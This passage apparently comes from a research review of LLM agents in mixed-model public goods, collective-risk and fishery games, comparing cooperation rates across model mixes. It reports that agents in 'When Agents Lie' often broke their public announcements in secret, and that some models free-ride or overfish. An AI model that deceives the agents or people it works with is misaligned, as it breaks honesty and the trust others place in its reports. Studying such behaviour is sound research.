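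Both results would fit the argument in *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) that better reasoning moves a model toward whatever the stated payoffs reward, whether that is cooperation or free-riding. A capable model told to maximise its points should then free-ride in a single round and cooperate when free-riding would lose it points later. Agents in *CoopEval* did mostly justify their choices by their own gain, including when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. It is less clear why o1-mini free-rode for 15 rounds without being told to be selfish, though it may have treated maximising its own payoff as the obvious aim.

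Changes in wording that add no information can also affect the results. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, cooperation by Qwen3 14B in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. Presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5 7B's public goods contributions by 21% of the endowment. The results at the two ends of a sweep, where every agent runs the same model, therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. A researcher who takes those results from someone else's experiment may mistake a difference in wording for an effect of group make-up.

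### A uniform group, for better or worse

Frontier models also differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. In cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while across successive versions of Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Upgrading every agent in a single-model group to a newer version might therefore greatly change how much the group contributes, even though all its agents still run the same model.

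These rates describe a model's disposition and say less about how its instances would treat each other. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other eight models in the frontier part of the study played only against programmed strategies, with one trial for each pairing. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Suppose two players with exactly those habits meet and both cooperate in the first round. The chance $p$ that either one cooperates then changes from round to round as

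$$p_{t+1} = 0.045 + 0.883\,p_t$$

and falls to about 59% by round ten. The estimate is rough, because the two rates pool different games and opponents and include final rounds, when players have least reason to cooperate. Still, a model can return cooperation more than nine times out of ten and lose it gradually in its own company.

Other models stop contributing all at once. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Huynh and colleagues report a similar shift toward defection at the end, in three-player groups that also knew the game would last ten rounds. In a mixed group, some members may keep contributing after others quit, but contributions end entirely if every member runs a model that defects in the last round.

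Downes and colleagues measured how alike the instances of one model are. Groups of four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro drew on a shared stock for eight periods. Each agent then stated how much it would take at each of ten possible levels of withdrawal by the others. When the prompt described payoffs with no lasting consequences, 92% of the Claude agents, 100% of the Llama agents and 95% of the Nova agents fell into a single type, which takes less when others take more. No agent in any version of the experiment was a free-rider, compared with about 30% of people in a well-known study of a different game.

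The absence of free-riders is weak evidence, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, because their environment contained no real dilemma. Agents always received what they asked for, and their withdrawals couldn't hurt anyone else. The agents' uniformity is more informative, though it may depend on their identical prompts. It also declined among Nova agents when agents had to keep a running balance above zero to stay in the game. The main type fell to 51% of Nova agents, while Claude and Llama agents remained nearly uniform.

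This type is unusual in human experiments. Taking less when others take more amounts to contributing more when others contribute less, which corresponds to a negative $s$ in the formula for conditional contributors. With $a=0.9$ and $s=-0.5$, four such agents each give 0.60 of their endowment. If a free-rider replaces one of them, the other three raise their contributions to about 0.68. Contributions in such a group would not collapse, but its members would keep contributing to the free-rider's benefit. It is unknown whether these models would behave this way if the free-rider caused them a real loss.

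Agents running the same model can also all make the mistake of taking too little. In the version with running balances, an agent needed to take an average of 13.75 units per period to survive. Claude agents took an average of 13.4, and 13 of the 60 went bankrupt, although taking more would have harmed nobody.

The evidence that sharing a model sustains cooperation is much weaker than the evidence that it makes outcomes consistent from one run to the next. Every group in Bin Tareaf's public goods game ran a single model, yet final contributions ranged from nothing to the whole endowment, depending on the model. Runs of the same model ended close together, with a standard deviation of at most a tenth of the endowment.

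Filling a group with one model, like sorting people by how cooperative they are, keeps out free-riders if the model contributes willingly, but removes anyone who might have raised contributions if it does not. Even the least cooperative students in Gächter and Thöni's sorted groups kept contributing until the last round. Agents running Qwen3 32B ended up contributing nothing, although they had just as little to gain from free-riding on each other.

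## What happens in a linear public goods game as one model replaces another?

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot trials and o1 in 20. This difference makes the two models useful for testing how a group's mix affects contributions. Li and Shirado then had groups of four play the ten-round game with all five possible mixes, from all GPT-4o to all o1.

According to the prompts that Li and Shirado published, each agent was told that it was in a group with three other participants and that future interaction was uncertain. The prompts didn't mention AI or any model. Each agent saw the results of every round but never learned how many rounds there would be, so it could not wait until the last one to free-ride. The agents had no way of recognising their own model, so any effect of the mix of models had to come from what the agents did.

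### From four GPT-4o agents to four o1 agents

Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average over the ten rounds, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These must be gains on top of the agents' endowments, since four agents that never contributed would keep 4,000 points in total. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so the largest possible gain is 4,000. The GPT-4o groups therefore contributed about 98% of the time and the o1 groups about 19%.

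The table's second column is calculated from first-round cooperation rates of 95% for GPT-4o and 20% for o1. The third column gives the additive benchmark, interpolated between the two measured totals.

| Seats: GPT-4o / o1 | Expected first-round cooperation | Ten-round gain on the straight line | What Li and Shirado report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 95% | 3,932 | Gain of 3,932; cooperation stays high |
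| 3 / 1 | 76% | 3,134 | GPT-4o cooperates less over time |
| 2 / 2 | 57.5% | 2,336 | Group cooperation ends below 50% |
| 1 / 3 | 39% | 1,538 | GPT-4o declines more steeply than with fewer o1 agents |
| 0 / 4 | 20% | 740 | Gain of 740; cooperation stays near 20% |

Li and Shirado give exact totals only for the two single-model groups and plot the totals for the three mixed groups. They report that each added o1 agent lowered the group's gain.

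The evenly split group started at 57.5% cooperation, exactly halfway between the single-model groups' 95% and 20%, as expected before the agents had seen one another play. Cooperation in the even group then fell below 50%, while the single-model groups stayed near 98% and 19%. The even group therefore ended at least eight percentage points below the straight line between the single-model groups, which has its midpoint at about 58%.

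The models adapted to each other. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, and o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, which Li and Shirado compare to people joining a bandwagon. With two agents of each model, the group's rate is the average of the two models' rates, so its fall of more than 7.5 points means GPT-4o's rate fell by over 15 points more than o1's rose. According to the preprint, the gap between the models was also vanishing. If they met at about 50%, GPT-4o's rate fell 45 points and o1's rose 30.

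Mutual adjustment doesn't have to lower the total. Suppose every agent follows the formula for conditional contributors with the same response $s$, and the models differ only in their starting amount $a$. Adding up the formula over all $N$ members gives

$$\sum_i c_i = \sum_i a_i + s\sum_i c_i \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \sum_i c_i = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{1-s}$$

so each swap changes the total by the same amount, and the curve is straight. With $s=0.6$, a model with $a=0.4$ contributes 100% of the time on its own and a model with $a=0.08$ contributes 20%. In an even group of four they move to 73% and 47%, and the average is still 60%. For the average to drop as it did in Li and Shirado's groups, GPT-4o must have responded more strongly to o1 than o1 did to GPT-4o, at least if their responses were roughly linear.

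The all-GPT-4o groups showed no sign of that response, and it is unclear what triggered it in GPT-4o. A GPT-4o agent that contributes alone is told that nobody else did and that it earned 50 points, half of what it put in. It might be matching the others or reacting to a bad result.

Cooperation does not seem to collapse suddenly as o1 replaces GPT-4o. Going from four GPT-4o agents to an even mix lowers the straight line by 40 points, all because o1 itself contributes less. If the even group ended just under 50%, the agents' reactions to each other lowered contributions by only another eight or nine points. Such reactions caused most of the decline in the earlier example of strong conditional contributors, where the newcomer never gave anything, regardless of what the others did. In contrast, o1 gave a fifth of the time and then more often.

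An agent that keeps its points always finishes the round 100 points ahead of a contributor in the same group. In the first round of the even mix, o1 agents could expect 195 points and GPT-4o agents 120. This lead shrinks as the two models' choices converge, and the published paper reports only that o1 tended to earn more "at least in early rounds". Members of an all-GPT-4o group could also expect 195 points in the first round, so an o1 agent in the even mix did no better than they did at first, and it did worse once cooperation fell. A lone o1 agent among three GPT-4o agents could expect more in the first round, about 233 points.

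### Did reasoning cause the decline?

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning pushes models toward choices that benefit the individual and harm the group. The sweep alone can't establish this, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Li and Shirado treat reasoning as the main difference, assuming that the two models share similar foundations because OpenAI released both in 2024.

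Their one-shot tests are better evidence, because some of them keep the model the same. When they made GPT-4o write out its reasoning in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut the rate by 57.7%. Switching on thinking mode lowered Qwen3-30B's rate from 64% to zero, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 99% to 93%.

Reasoning probably lowers contributions in this game, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking contributed four times as often as DeepSeek-V3 without it. Affonso found across a wider set of games that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning capability, size or generation does. The more recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested free-ride in a single round whether or not they reason first.

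Switching on thinking in one Qwen3-30B seat at a time would separate the two explanations, since every agent would keep the same weights. Why o1 gave so little matters less for the narrower question of how its share affected contributions. The larger problem is that the experiment used only one pair of models, both from the same developer and long superseded. Li and Shirado also always listed the contributing option first, and they acknowledge that the order may have affected the answers. In preliminary tests, o1 cooperated more when its endowment was larger, so the 20% also depends partly on the 100-point endowment.

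### Newer models that announce their plans

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in a similar game with announcements. Five agents had five tokens each per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.5, so each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every member. Each agent planned its move privately, announced a move publicly, then chose in secret. There was no direct penalty for departing from the announcement, but after each round the agent saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted them.

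For each pair of models, Shi and colleagues tested every possible split of five seats, including groups running only one model. They gave each split 20 runs of ten rounds each and instructed every agent to maximise its own payout.

We can work out contributions from the reported payoffs. Every contributed token adds half a token to the group's total, so if members contribute $x$ tokens on average, their average payoff is $5 + 0.5x$. This gives average contributions of 1.18 tokens in Claude's single-model groups, 0.76 in Llama's and 0.30 in GPT-5.2's. Over the rounds, Claude agents went from giving nothing for two rounds to giving 2.1 tokens in the last, whereas Llama agents started at 2.0 and fell to 0.4. GPT-5.2 agents briefly gave one token each and ended near zero.

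The next table shows average contributions, out of five tokens, when an agent running another model replaced one member of these groups.

| Four agents run | One agent runs | Straight line | Group mean, newcomer announces first | Group mean, newcomer announces last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
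| Claude | Llama | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Five of the six mixes fall below the straight line, and four of them fall below what either model contributed on its own. A GPT-5.2 group with a Claude agent added, for example, contributed almost nothing, even though Claude contributed more than GPT-5.2 when each model played only with its own instances.

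Ordinary conditional contribution doesn't explain this. If every agent gives more when others give more, then under the formula a mixed group would settle at or above the contribution level of the less generous model. Some other part of the interaction must have worked less well, most likely the announcements. Shi and colleagues argue that the models interpret announcements in incompatible ways, with some treating them as commitments and others as cheap talk.

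One Llama agent may do so much damage in a Claude group because it keeps trust from developing. In Claude-only groups, agents always broke their announcements in the first round but did so only 8% of the time in the last, and their average trust in each other rose from 1.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale as their contributions grew. In Llama-only groups, agents broke their announcements at least 83% of the time in every round. This explanation is a guess, because the clearest evidence for incompatible readings comes from a different game, in which diners split a restaurant bill.

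The middle of these curves is uncertain because the results for groups split three to two are harder to believe. Three GPT-5.2 agents with two Llama agents averaged 1.28 tokens, more than groups of either model alone, while three Llama agents with two GPT-5.2 agents averaged only 0.19. In five of the six such groups, the minority agents' earnings advantage or disadvantage also reversed compared with the four-to-one groups. The minority agents spoke second and fourth in the three-to-two groups, which may have mattered, but mixed-up labels could produce the same reversal.

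With 20 runs per cell, some of the smaller gaps in the table could also be noise. Every single-model group contributed less than a quarter of its endowment on average, and the largest departure from the line was only 0.82 tokens, or 16% of the endowment. Nobody appears to have repeated Li and Shirado's sweep, without announcements, on models released in 2026.

### Games with one seat per model

Tournaments that mix different models in each group can show the effect of giving one seat to a particular model, but they show little about the effect of giving it a second or third. In Lech Mazur's *PGG-Bench*, 18 models from 2024 and early 2025 played in random groups of five. Each player started with 20 tokens and could contribute any part of its balance to a fund that was multiplied by 1.6. Balances carried over for ten rounds, and players could send public messages and pay to punish each other.

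Because the groups were random, a model's effect on its group can be estimated from its partners' final balances. The partners of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most generous contributor, did well. The partners of DeepSeek R1, which contributed the smallest fraction of its tokens, finished with the least. Some of that difference may come from punishment or other players' reactions, because final balances depend on more than the model's own contributions.

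Mazur told the models to maximise their tokens relative to the other players, which gives them more reason than usual not to contribute. A contribution gives every member the same amount, so the contributor falls behind each other player by the full amount it put in, however large the multiplier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 237 tokens, the most of any model, but ranked thirteenth, while the top-ranked model, o1, averaged 154. Low contributions in this tournament are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would do if only their own total counted.

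Messages made a large difference to contributions across the whole group. With messages, the fraction contributed rose through the middle rounds and dropped at the end. Without them, it started at 37% and fell to 25% by the ninth round. But Shi and colleagues' agents also communicated and still gave little, so communication doesn't reliably raise contributions. A sweep with messages may also have a quite different shape from one without.

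*OpenSocialJax* tests the newest models. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent shared a polluted river with agents running GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Cleaning takes time away from collecting apples, but apples grow for everyone only if the river is clean enough. The DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning over five trials. The Claude agent noted that another agent never cleaned, but still did a growing share of the cleaning itself. The mixed team collected more apples than a team running only one of the other four models, whichever model that was.

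GPT-4o, by contrast, cut back when its partners did. The games may explain part of the difference, because a contribution in the linear game always returns half its value to the giver, while an hour of cleaning can determine whether any apples grow. The comparison also uses only three generated maps.

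## How does group make-up affect success when contributions must reach a target?

When a group has to reach a target, a small drop in contributions can turn almost certain success into almost certain failure. Huynh and colleagues found two models whose single-model groups differed by only 8% in contributions, but at the three risk levels used for mixed groups, one model's groups always reached the target and the other's never did.

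Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 mixed games, compared with Li and Shirado's 300. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20 (Claude, Gemini, Luna, Qwen and Grok from here on). They picked one model per developer that a company might plausibly use to run many agents, so none is its developer's strongest. Each of the ten pairs of models played ten games for every combination of the five mixes and three risk levels (10%, 50% and 90%).

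### Why an equal split leaves no slack

In this game, six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a lottery decides whether they lose what they kept. Six players who pay 2 in every round reach exactly 120. If one of them skips one payment, the group ends with 118 and faces the same lottery as a group that paid nothing. After nine rounds of equal payments the pool holds 108, so the group needs 12 more units in the last round, or 2 from each player. One player could cover for another by paying 4, but all six choose at the same time, so they don't learn of a missed payment until the round is over.

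People also have trouble hitting the target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, report that most groups in the original human experiment missed it by a small margin. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, asked people to program simple agents for a four-player version with a target of 80. When the agents could contribute 0, 2 or 4, groups averaged 91.8 units in their first game and 79.85 after the players had revised their programs. The second average is almost exactly the target, but totals varied a lot between groups, and a group that falls just below 80 still fails.

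A group can therefore succeed reliably if its members are very precise or pay a little extra early on. An extra 2 units covers one missed payment and costs the group less than 1% of its money.

The language models could not talk to each other. Each agent's prompt included the rules and every player's past contributions, but not the running total or which models were playing. The prompt described the pool as a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target, and included two hints at an equal split of 2 per round, but it did not specify what the agent should aim for.

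### Five models on their own

Huynh and colleagues first ran 110 games per model, with that model in all six seats and ten games at each risk level from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average contribution per agent at three of those risk levels. It also shows how often agents contributed exactly 2 in every round and how often groups reached the target, both across all 110 games.

| Model | Zero risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Paid 2 every round | Reached target |
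|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 17% | 98% |
| Gemini | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4% | 2% |
| Grok | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 2% | 100% |

Gemini agents reached the target by contributing precisely. Claude agents usually contributed 2 but sometimes 4, and most of them stopped if the pool had reached 120. Luna agents contributed nothing at zero risk, which is sensible because missing the target carried no risk of loss. At the other risk levels, their groups reached the target in 77 of 100 games.

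Qwen agents paid 2 units in almost all of the first nine rounds, but 95% of them paid nothing in the tenth. All their groups would have reached the target of 120 units if each agent had repeated its ninth-round payment. Groups of Grok agents reached the target in the seventh round on average, but each agent then paid another 13 units unnecessarily.

Grok had the highest success rate and Qwen the lowest. At a 90% risk, an agent could expect to end with 2.6 units in an all-Grok group and 2.2 in an all-Qwen group, while Gemini agents kept 20. The Grok and Qwen agents would have done better if nobody in their group had contributed, which leaves each player with 4 units on average.

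In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%, whereas the models' success rates barely depended on the risk once it was above zero.

### One agent that skips the last payment

Qwen's habit explains most of the failures in mixed groups. The table shows the percentage of games that reached the target as Qwen replaces each of the other models, across all three risk levels. Each mixed-group entry covers 30 games, and each single-model entry covers 60.

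| Other model | 0 Qwen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100 | 37 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Luna | 78 | 30 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | 100 | 100 | 93 | 77 | 70 | 23 | 0 |
| Grok | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 83 | 0 |

Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups always reached it. Groups of four Gemini and two Qwen agents never did. In the mixes where every game failed, the reported payoffs imply that each Gemini agent still gave about 20 units and each Qwen agent a little over 18, much as they did in groups of their own model. Replacing one Gemini agent with a Qwen agent lowers the total by less than 2 units, but that is enough to make a group that would have contributed exactly 120 miss the target.

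For nine rounds, a typical Qwen agent's record looked the same as a Gemini agent's, so the Gemini agents had no warning that Qwen agents might contribute nothing in the last round. When the pool stood at exactly 108 before the last round of a mixed game, Qwen agents contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini agents.

Skipping the last payment would make some sense in a linear public goods game, where nobody can retaliate after the final round. With a target, that payment may be worth far more than it costs. An agent that has paid 18 units has 22 left. If the other five are about to complete their share, paying 2 more leaves it with 20 for certain. Skipping leaves it with 22 only if the lottery spares the group, so skipping is better on average only when

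$$(1-p) \times 22 > 20, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

So even at the lowest risk in the mixed games, the Qwen agent grouped with five Gemini agents loses slightly by skipping. In an all-Qwen group, an agent that expected the other five to skip would be right to skip too. But Qwen agents do not seem to reason about the pool. Across all the games with the original prompt, they skipped 93% of the time both when their payment was needed and when the others' usual payments would have been enough.

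Huynh and colleagues checked how many failures could be explained by Qwen agents contributing nothing in the last round. They took the 323 failed mixed games that included Qwen, replaced each Qwen agent's last-round zero with a 2, and changed nothing else. The pool then reached 120 in 298 of them, or 92%. This is a recalculation of recorded games, not a new experiment, and in many of the games it changes several agents' moves at once. No agent could have reacted to the extra contributions, because the game ended with that round, but a new prompt that stopped Qwen agents from contributing zero at the end might also change what agents did earlier.

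Gemini groups with a lone Qwen agent succeeded 37% of the time, which is better than the additive benchmark predicts, so their collapse does not reflect a strong interaction between the two models. If the Qwen agent had behaved as Qwen agents do among themselves, it would have made its last payment about 5% of the time, and the group would have succeeded about that often. When Qwen played with five scripted players who always paid 2, the group reached the target in only 3 of 50 games. Those scripted players behaved just as Gemini does, so the difference must come from something else, perhaps from Qwen always having the first seat in the scripted games.

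Claude groups could still succeed with a Qwen agent because Claude agents contributed more than the target required. Six Claude agents contributed about 127 units in total, enough to reach the target even with three missed contributions. In groups with Claude, there is also evidence that the models affected each other. If two Claude agents and four Qwen agents had behaved as they did in single-model groups, they would have contributed about 116 units and should usually have failed, but they succeeded 70% of the time. A Qwen agent contributed 20.5 units in a group with five Claude agents, compared with 18.4 in an all-Qwen group. It is unclear why Qwen contributed more, but the increase helped the group.

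One Grok agent was usually enough for a group with five Qwen agents to reach the target. These groups succeeded in 25 of 30 games, compared with seven for groups with a single Claude agent and none for groups with a single Gemini agent. If the five Qwen agents each contribute 2 units for nine rounds and then stop, the pool holds 90 units, 30 short of the target. A Grok agent that contributes 4 units every round adds 40.

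### When a more generous partner makes failure more likely

Only 62 of the 385 failed mixed games had no Qwen agent in them. Luna was present in 61 of those.

Luna agents adjusted their last-round contributions to what the pool still needed. They skipped only 2% of the time when the group needed their payment, but 53% of the time when the other five could reach the target by contributing 2 units each. Skipping in the second case is a reasonable way for one agent to save money, but the group can miss the target if several agents do it at once.

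Suppose an all-Luna group has 108 units after nine rounds. Everyone's payment is needed, each agent skips with a probability of 2%, and all six pay 89% of the time. Now suppose one agent has paid an extra 2 units along the way, so that the pool holds 110. The group can afford one skipped payment, but each agent now skips 53% of the time. If they decide independently and nobody pays 4, the chance that no more than one of them skips is

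$$0.47^6 + 6 \times 0.53 \times 0.47^5 \approx 8\%$$

The extra payment has made success much less likely. Actual Luna groups show a weaker form of the same pattern. Groups with exactly 108 units before the last round reached the target in 92% of 99 games, while groups that were ahead, with 110 to 118 units, reached it in 27% of 26 games.

All-Luna groups succeeded 78% of the time. Replacing one Luna agent with Claude lowered the success rate to 53%, even though Claude contributes more. The rate was 60% with two Claudes, 73% with three, 83% with four and 97% with five. Replacing one Luna agent with Gemini instead raised the rate from 78% to 90%. The two replacements probably differ in effect because Gemini contributes exactly 2 each round, which keeps the pool at a level where every contribution clearly counts.

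The evidence for the dip is modest because it rests on few games, with 16 successes in 30 compared with 47 in 60. Sampling error could move a 30-game success rate near 50% by about 18 percentage points either way. But the mechanism is visible in the agents' last-round choices, which come from many more games.

Luna and Qwen therefore cause failures for opposite reasons. A Qwen agent skips contributing no matter how much is in the pool, so a surplus protects the group by covering the missed contribution. Luna agents respond to a small surplus by skipping, and together they may skip more contributions than the surplus can cover.

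### What partners do beside Grok

Groups that mixed Grok with Gemini or Claude always reached the target, so each agent's payoff was 40 minus its contribution, and we can calculate contributions exactly from payoffs. The next table shows contributions in the groups that mixed Gemini and Grok, averaged over the three risk levels. The straight line is the additive benchmark for the group's total.

| Grok seats | Each Gemini agent pays | Each Grok agent pays | Group total | Straight line |
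|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | – | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 25.5 | 123 | 135 |
| 2 | 19.1 | 26.8 | 130 | 150 |
| 3 | 17.9 | 28.0 | 138 | 165 |
| 4 | 16.3 | 31.4 | 158 | 180 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 32.1 | 175 | 195 |
| 6 | – | 34.9 | 210 | 210 |

Every mix of models contributed 12 to 27 units less than the agents' behaviour in single-model groups would suggest. In the linear game, this would have left the group worse off, but here every group still reached the target of 120, so the agents wasted less.

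Huynh and colleagues measured how far each agent's payments fell below 2 per round. Beside Grok, 88% of Gemini's shortfall came after the pool had reached the target, when stopping leaves nobody worse off. The figure for Claude was 91%. The researchers' description of the falling contributions in the second column as free-riding on generous partners therefore fits Gemini poorly.

Gemini's response also accounts for less of the gap than Grok's behaviour does. In groups with three agents of each model, the Gemini agents together contributed about 6 units less than they would have among themselves, and the Grok agents about 21 less. Some of this may be chance. When playing with scripted partners, Grok opened with 4 units in about half its games and 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that contribution, so its total over a game was often close to either 20 or 40. An average over 30 such games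 can easily be off by a few units.

Luna was the free-rider, as its contributions fell from 18.7 units beside one Grok agent to 10.5 beside five. About two-thirds of its shortfall came before the group had reached the target. Groups of five Lunas and one Grok succeeded 77% of the time, about as often as all-Luna groups, so the one generous member did not make them more reliable. Groups with two or more Groks exceeded the target by so much that Luna's lower contributions hardly affected their success.

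A theoretical model in *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) predicts something similar. It simulates groups that mix players who copy whatever has earned the most with artificial agents whose behaviour never changes. At high risk, the adaptive players cooperated much less beside cooperative agents and more beside uncooperative ones. Luna's behaviour beside Grok matches the first result. The second would require players to notice that their partners are falling short, which players beside Qwen could not have done until the last round was over.

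### Do the models follow a default?

Huynh and colleagues argue that most of these models follow a default, meaning that their contributions stay almost the same as the risk changes under the same prompt. The strongest evidence comes from games with no risk, where a contribution costs the giver money and helps nobody. Four of the five models still gave about as much in these games as they did at other risk levels.

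Paying at a low but positive risk is easier to defend. A player who dislikes risk may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Economists often describe such a player by giving an amount of money $w$ the value $w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a $\gamma$ of zero means indifference to risk and higher values mean more caution. For values below 1, the player prefers the certain 20 when

$$20^{1-\gamma} \ge (1-p)\,40^{1-\gamma} \qquad\Longleftrightarrow\qquad \gamma \ge 1 - \log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

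At a 10% risk, $\gamma$ has to be at least 0.85, which Huynh and colleagues count as strong risk aversion. At zero risk, the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40, so an agent would choose the 40 however risk-averse it is.

The agents could often identify which choice had the higher average payoff. In separate calls that did not affect the game, Huynh and colleagues asked one agent per group to compare contributing 2 every round and succeeding with contributing nothing and failing. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At a 10% risk, these three models almost always said that contributing nothing gave the higher average payoff. Yet the same agents contributed almost the same amount at that risk (20.1 units) as at a 90% risk (20.3 units).

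That result is weaker than it looks, because the question is only about averages and is based on the assumption that the group fails if the agent pays nothing. A cautious agent could answer it correctly and still pay.

"Default" is a less convincing description of how the models treated their partners. In another 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues put one model with five scripted players. In some games the scripted players always contributed nothing, so the group could not reach the target. In others they always contributed 4, so the group could not miss it. A selfish agent that knew this would contribute nothing in either case, but no agent in any of these games did that. However, the agents didn't know that their partners followed a script, and it is reasonable to contribute for a few rounds to find out what partners will do.

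Contributions made after the outcome was certain are more telling. If the partners always give 4, they add 20 units a round and reach 120 by round six without the agent's help. If they give nothing, the six players can add at most 96 units in the four rounds after that, so the group has already failed unless the agent has contributed 24, the most it could have by then. Claude, Gemini and Luna almost entirely stopped contributing after round six. Qwen wasted another 12 units with partners who gave nothing and 8 with partners who gave 4, while Grok wasted 11 and 16 respectively. Some of that waste may come from bad arithmetic, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

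The type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, and the risk explained almost none. So Claude, Gemini and Luna adapted to the other players but not to the size of the risk. Adapting to other players is more relevant for predicting how a mixed group will behave, and the study's title, *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, understates this adaptation.

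The prompt also matters a great deal. Huynh and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt in single-model groups. The table shows average contributions per agent, pooled over risks of 10% and 90%.

| Prompt | Claude | Gemini | Luna | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Without the equal-split hints | 21.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Same rules, formal rewording | 20.9 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
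| Neutral wording | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| Neutral wording with a selfish goal | 20.0 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 37.7 |

The neutral wording removed phrases such as "climate account" and "must", but the models still contributed, even at zero risk, so the moral tone of the original prompt was not the main reason they contributed. The selfish version added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, this cut Claude's contributions from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok still gave 36.7. With the selfish wording, only Luna's contributions varied with the size of the risk as the game's averages suggest they should, at 7.7 units for 10% risk and 20.1 for 90%.

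Claude and Gemini hardly changed in this table, but Qwen and Grok, the two models that mattered most in the mixed groups, did. Without the hints, all-Qwen groups went from never reaching the target to reaching it in all 30 games, though they contributed far more than they needed to. Under the formal rewording, every Qwen agent contributed nothing in the last round, and Grok contributed only slightly more than its share. Five Qwens and one Grok behaving this way would contribute about 111 units in total, so the mix that reached the target in 25 of 30 games would probably miss it.

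Huynh and colleagues ran the mixed games with the original prompt only. They also acknowledge that they tested one game, in English, ran it ten times per condition, and kept each model's agents together in fixed blocks of seats. The general lesson about slack should hold for any models because it follows from the rules of the game. But which model makes a group miss the target and which one helps it reach the target may depend on a few words in the prompt.

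## How many restrained agents does a shared resource need?

A group with a target can still reach it after a missed payment if it has some slack. Overfishing is harder to recover from, because fish caught too early can't breed and the group starts the next month with a smaller stock. Curvo and colleagues found that four restrained agents out of five kept a lake stocked for a year, three did so in one run out of three, and two never did. With a different restrained model, even four were not enough.

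### From five DeepSeek agents to none

In the GovSim fishery, five agents share a lake. After each month's catch, the remaining fish stock doubles, up to 100 tons. The agents talk only after seeing what everyone caught that month.

The agents therefore make their first catch before any discussion. A full lake can replace 50 tons a month, or ten tons per agent, and the agents have to work that out from the rules. In groups running only DeepSeek-V3, agents averaged just under ten tons each a month and never overfished. Agents running GPT-4o-mini each took 20 tons in the first month and left nothing. Twenty tons is a fifth of the lake, so they may have divided the fish equally and failed to account for the need to leave some, though this is a guess.

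Curvo and colleagues then tested every mix of the two models. The table shows the average of three runs for each mix. An agent that takes ten tons every month ends with 120 tons.

| Seats: DeepSeek-V3 / GPT-4o-mini | Months survived | Runs that lasted 12 months | Tons caught per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 | 12.0 | all | 119.4 |
| 4 / 1 | 12.0 | all | 95.9 |
| 3 / 2 | 6.3 | one of three | 43.1 |
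| 2 / 3 | 1.0 | none | 24.0 |
| 1 / 4 | 1.3 | none | 23.6 |
| 0 / 5 | 1.0 | none | 20.0 |

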